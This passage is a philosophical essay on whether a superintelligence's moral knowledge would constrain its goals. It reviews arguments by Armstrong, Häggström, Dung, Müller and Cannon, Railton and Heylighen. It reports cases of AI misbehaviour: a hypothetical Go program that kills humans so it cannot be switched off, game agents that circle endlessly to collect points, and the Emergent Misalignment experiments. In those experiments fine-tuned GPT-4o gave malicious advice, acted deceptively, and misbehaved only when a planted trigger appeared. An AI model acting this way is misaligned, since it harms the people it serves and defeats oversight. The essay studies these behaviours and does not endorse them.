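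These are arguments about what could exist, and Armstrong admits that they do not prove the thesis for machines that people could build. For those he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little. He distinguishes two ways of denying this claim. "Convergence" is the view that every superintelligence people designed would have one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" is the more modest view that there are some large classes of goals that none of them could have.

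Armstrong thinks convergence very unlikely, because designers who wanted a different goal would foresee it and do all they could to prevent it. If they failed, it is not clear why their machines should all end up with the same few goals rather than a wide variety of accidental ones. He finds incompleteness more plausible. He also quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The joke has less force against Müller and Cannon, since a superintelligence, unlike a chess computer, would know that people are hungry.

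Armstrong's arguments do not require values to be unknowable. The oracle could be the world's leading expert on ethics, and the machine connected to it would never query it about ethics. People who think that moral knowledge changes what an agent wants will answer that the example works only because the knowledge is in one machine and the goal is in another.

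## The ethics expert who does not care: whether moral knowledge would change an agent's goals

Suppose a superintelligence knows more about ethics than any philosopher, and hospitals ask for its advice, but it wants only to make paperclips. If moral truths can be known, it is not obvious that such a machine could exist.

### Häggström's tall order

Häggström thinks that a superintelligence would be bound to act morally only if three things were true:

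1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but two of his names for its parts can mislead. He uses "moral cognitivism" for the claim that intelligent agents can learn the true morality, whereas philosophers normally use "cognitivism" for the view that moral judgements are beliefs. An error theorist is a cognitivist in the normal sense but thinks there is no true morality to learn. Häggström uses "moral internalism" for the claim that agents who learn the true morality will always act on it, whereas most internalists say only that a person who judges an act right has some motivation to do it. A nurse who judges that she ought to stay late may feel some motivation to stay and still go home, which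 is compatible with the usual view but not with Häggström's claim.

Häggström doubts that all three claims are true, but he admits that if they are, part of his case fails. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not notice that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But someone might say that she cares only about money, and then give up her career to look after her brother. She may have always cared about something else, or she may have changed. Häggström's answer rules out change by assuming a stable final goal, which is the circularity he admits to.

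A machine that was certain to act morally might still be bad for us. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a moral superintelligence would use our matter to make something that produces more of it. If people could choose the machine's goals, they could choose a compromise. Bostrom suggested using almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. People could not choose this compromise if every superintelligence had to follow the true morality.

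### An expert who is not moved

Dung accepts, for the sake of argument, that there are moral truths and that a superintelligence would know them. He also accepts strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Together, these assumptions seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

He argues that it does not follow, because of what strong internalists say about amoralists. Imagine a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives his friends good advice, but never feels any inclination to follow it himself. Strong internalists can accept that such people exist, but they say the professor is not making moral judgements. Perhaps he uses "ought" in what Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly what other people call obligatory, or perhaps he has not fully grasped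 the concept. On these accounts, however clever he is, his judgements don't count as moral because they don't move him.

Strong internalism is compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine would not be making a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung remarks. The word "vegetarian" works similarly. We only call people vegetarians if they avoid meat, but we can't conclude that someone who studies vegetarianism will stop eating beef.

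An internalist might object that this machine lacks moral knowledge because it makes no moral judgements. If that is right, a machine can be superintelligent without moral knowledge, and Häggström's second claim is false.

McDowell's view that kind people are moved by the way they see another's distress is harder to answer in this way. On his view, the machine would be missing something about the people it killed, and failing to notice things is usually a defect of intelligence. Dung would have to say that this failure needn't make the machine worse at achieving its goals. That is probably true of many plans, since a con man can see exactly how frightened an old woman is and exploit her fear without being moved by it.

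Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which someone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she meets a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Michael Smith holds a view of this kind. It allows that a severely depressed nurse can judge that she ought to get up and feel no motivation, because she doesn't meet the condition. A paperclip maximiser is hardly psychologically normal, so it might not meet the condition either. If the condition is practical rationality, the answer depends on whether that requires more than choosing good means to one's ends, since a machine can be excellent at that and lack the ability to respond to moral reasons. Many internalists also think that other desires can defeat moral motivation.

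To show that the argument he rejects has popular premises, Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. These are its figures for metaethicists, who specialise in questions about the nature of morality:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism | realism: 65.35% | anti-realism: 25.88% | 11.40% |
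| Moral internalism or externalism | internalism: 41.18% | externalism: 44.80% | 16.74% |

If answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists (0.65 × 0.41) would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. Some of this group will be conditional internalists, and the survey did not ask about moral scepticism. Probably only a small minority of specialists believe everything that Häggström's tall order requires, but that does not show they are wrong.

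### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon object to the way people argue from the orthogonality thesis to the danger of AI. They set out the argument like this:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind that people have and a superintelligence has much more of. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If so, the argument fails in the same way as concluding that Tom can cash a cheque because he is at the bank, when he is fishing from a river bank.

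If we repair the argument by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout, Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise, because generally intelligent beings can think about their goals. An adult who plays chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A superintelligence should be at least as good at this kind of thinking.

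Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Chess programs already play far better than people and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to reason about that world. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

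Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking which goals matter now and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general gives up the battle to serve a goal she already had. A paperclip maximiser could do the same, for example by closing one factory to build two others. The comparison would support their argument better if the general had come to believe that her side deserved to lose the war. People do sometimes change their minds like this, and it is fair to ask why a superintelligence couldn't.

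Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider a thought without concluding that it is true. It could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe so. Whether it would conclude that some things matter more than Go therefore depends on what "matter more" means. If it means "contribute more to winning at Go", the claim is false and the machine will reject it.

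This reply works only if there are no moral truths independent of the machine's goal, or if the machine can't find them. If it can find them, it may well agree that human lives matter more than Go. Opponents of the reply must then show that the machine would act differently as a result. Müller and Cannon consider a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation. They ask whether such a machine is possible, whether a superintelligence could have no motivation at all, and whether it would be a threat if it had none. But a machine with no moral motivation may still be strongly motivated by something else, as the paperclip maximiser is.

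Being able to revise a goal also doesn't give an agent a reason to revise it. Dung uses the example of someone who wants his football team to win. Giving up that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, because he might join the other side. A paperclip maximiser has the same kind of reason to keep its goal.

People do revise their goals, however, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, since few people would say that everything they care about is a means to eating and breathing, and hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. His other suggestion, that the final goals of AI systems come from a process unrelated to their reasoning, is more plausible for current systems.

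### Whether a mind that reasons well would see it

The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would probably, though not necessarily, have goals that fit them. Moral truths would be part of reality, and intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs about reality, so they would tend to have true moral beliefs. On this view, believing that something is wrong is also a strong reason and motive not to do it.

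People who argue this way often compare morality with mathematics. A machine would have to know calculus to take over the world, and it would surely know that there are no married bachelors. It can't learn either by observation. If it can reason its way to such truths, they ask why it could not also reason its way to the truth that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little. We can also imagine a machine that is brilliant at everything except biology and rejects evolution, but nobody expects a mind that reasons well in general to end up like that.

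The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because someone who makes a mistake in arithmetic will sooner or later contradict herself, while a machine that values only paperclips need not. If reasoning mainly makes an agent's views more consistent, then two agents who start with different values may both reason perfectly and never agree. The forum argument works only if reasoning can do more than this, perhaps by letting us see directly that some things are not worth wanting. The intuitionists believed something close to this, but they had trouble explaining what to do when two people see different things.

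The conclusion also depends on several steps, and small doubts about each add up. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident that there are moral truths, 80 per cent that a superintelligence would find them if there are, and 80 per cent that they would then govern its goals. She should be only about 51 per cent confident that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). One commenter on the post adds that a machine might overpower humanity long before it was intelligent enough to discover moral truths. The post accepts that a person who sees no general link between moral belief and motivation can reject the argument.

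Even if the argument succeeds, it does not refute Bostrom, because his thesis is only about what is possible, and something can be possible but very unlikely. Nearly all parents care about their children, for example, but some have not. Bostrom's thesis also doesn't imply that a paperclip maximiser is likely, and how much people should worry depends on how likely one is. The post is really aimed at Armstrong's claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little.

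One objection to Bostrom is that a machine blind to moral truths would be bad at outwitting people. This objection does concern what is possible, because a blind spot limits the goals that an agent can pursue well. Parfit's man who never minds future pain on a Tuesday can plan a bank robbery perfectly. But if his goal is to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he will plan badly, because he will keep booking painful operations for Tuesdays. If blindness to moral truths is a similar handicap, and grasping them would stop a machine from harming people, then the large part of Bostrom's graph that combines great intelligence with harmful goals might be empty.

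That would still leave some dangerous machines. One might work so secretly that nobody noticed until it was too late, and another might be so powerful that it did not need to predict what people would do.

### Learning facts and values together

Peter Railton, who defended the view that moral facts are natural facts, suspects that moral ability and general intelligence develop together. In a talk abstract published in Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), he starts from foraging animals. An animal learns what to expect in different places, including how good or bad things will be for it. A squirrel learns where the nuts are in a wood and which trees are worth the climb through the same learning process.

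Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately to them. Dung quotes Railton's suggestion that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. If so, it might be a deep feature of any machine with high general intelligence, "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities. According to Dung, Railton supports this partly with evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits.

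Dung answers that a machine could be excellent at moral reasoning and not care about morality. But the capacity Railton describes includes responding appropriately, so a machine that noticed people's suffering and ignored it would lack that capacity. Dung's better point is that Railton is talking about what would normally happen. Even if abilities usually develop together, a machine could have one without the other.

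The squirrel example also supports less than Railton needs. The squirrel learns what is good for squirrels, and a paperclip maximiser could learn in the same way which hills contain iron. Perhaps no mind can learn much without preferring some things to others, but those preferences need not be moral. Railton could add that a mind living among others must also keep track of what is good for them. But a good con man does this as well as a good nurse, so it doesn't require caring about other people.

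Dung also has a positive argument, based on how people build AI systems. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and the system learns to get a high score. Designers can train a system to do well by almost any such rule, as long as the rule doesn't give rewards too rarely. For example, game-playing programs have become skilful at something pointless, moving in endless circles because this earned points, without playing the game as their designers intended.

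Dung admits that the argument may not extend to a superintelligence. Perhaps a system can learn to play one game under almost any reward function, but can learn to handle the whole range of real problems only under a few. The argument may also fail for systems trained in other ways. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, Dung says, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities. Railton's hypothesis could be developed into such a claim, and evidence about how minds learn would then count for or against it.

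### What training does to language models

Language models are the closest thing we have to a machine expert on ethics. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett say there is growing evidence that the more capable models in use agree better with people's moral intuitions. They think this is largely due to safety training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of. They say that capable models without such training, or whose owners have trained it away, do not show the same agreement. If they are right, the agreement supports the forum argument less than it might seem to.

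In nine studies of their own, with 3,895 participants, they found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In one study, participants read about either an AI or a man called Tom who suddenly became much more intelligent. Although the instructions defined "intelligence" as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were, participants expected both the AI and Tom to become more concerned with helping others and avoiding harm. The effect was about twice as large for the AI. This doesn't show that the participants were wrong, but it suggests that our sense that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is absurd may come from a habit of thought that we would have whether or not such a machine was possible.

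A series of experiments comes closer to testing whether a model's conduct follows its moral judgements. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

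Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026) of the later version in *Nature* reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o rarely did. It also reports that on one particular set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave bad answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. The researchers found the same effect in other models, including one from Alibaba.

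In that version, Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley (2026) also compared these models with others fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The comparison models complied but did not misbehave more widely. The models trained on insecure code typically kept refusing openly harmful requests, but gave harmful answers when nobody had asked for harm.

This looks a little like an expert who can still tell right from wrong but no longer cares. However, a refusal is not a moral judgement, and may be only a habit left over from earlier training. A direct test would be to ask a model whether an act was wrong and then give it a chance to do it. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers to the unrelated questions were also acceptable, and saying that AI should enslave people does not show that the model would try to do it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers could not fully explain the effect.

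In one variation of the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment*, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write such code but did not start misbehaving elsewhere. So the wider misbehavior in the main experiment seems to depend on what the code suggests about the assistant's purposes, and not just on the code. This fits the idea that a model's values are connected, which Railton might welcome. But connections among values, which helped bad conduct spread in the main experiment, are different from a connection between values and intelligence.

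In the other variation, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present. The trigger changed the model's conduct, though presumably not its knowledge of ethics. This is better evidence than the refusals that moral knowledge, or whatever language models have in its place, need not control what a system does.

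### The values that thinking needs

In August 2026 Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no mind could be intelligent without values to guide it. A language model writing a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10 to the power of 2,000 possible sequences to choose from, too many for any computer to score and pick the best. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly everything it could consider, and the difficulty of knowing what to ignore is called the frame problem.

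Heylighen thinks that a machine with a single goal could not work out which things to consider. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to think about rust, termites, nesting birds, sunspots and so on without end. Animals avoid this problem because evolution gave them many separate preferences. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it is poisoned. Language models avoid it because they continue a text in the way people probably would, and people's values affect what they write. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will say something like "morally wrong". Heylighen says that a model asked for the best way to make paperclips would never suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

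Heylighen, however, defines "values" very broadly, as any systematic preferences, and in this sense it may be true that nobody can think without values. A mathematician has to prefer promising lines of proof to hopeless ones, but she could have that preference and still be willing to kill. Chess programs also need shortcuts, because they can't examine every possible game, and they beat all human players while pursuing only a win. Heylighen could rightly reply that chess is much simpler than the world, but this leaves open whether a machine could learn equally good shortcuts for the world while pursuing only paperclips.

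He has a stronger case when he says that a model that learns from human writing will pick up human values. That makes some goals more likely than others in the machines people are now building. But GPT-4o also learned from human writing, and a little extra training on bad code was enough to make it say that AI should enslave humanity.

### Four combinations

The table shows what follows for the orthogonality thesis depending on whether values can be known and whether moral judgement motivates. "Can be known" means that a sufficiently intelligent agent could find out what is right. "Motivates" means that coming to believe an act is wrong makes an agent want to avoid it. This must be an effect of the belief, not just a result of defining moral judgements as beliefs that motivate.

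| | Moral judgement motivates | Moral judgement does not motivate |
|---|---|---|
| **Values can be known** | The thesis is in trouble if every superintelligence would discover what is right and the motivation would always win. If some could fail to discover it, or had stronger desires, the thesis could still be true, though bad goals might be rare. | Moral knowledge is no threat to the thesis. A machine could know that making paperclips is a bad goal and carry on. |
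| **Values cannot be known** | No machine will discover which goals are good, but moral beliefs that are false or unjustified could still limit what it pursues. The thesis does not follow. | No moral belief will limit a machine's goals by itself. This supports the thesis, but would do so equally if values could be known. The way minds learn might still rule out some goals. |
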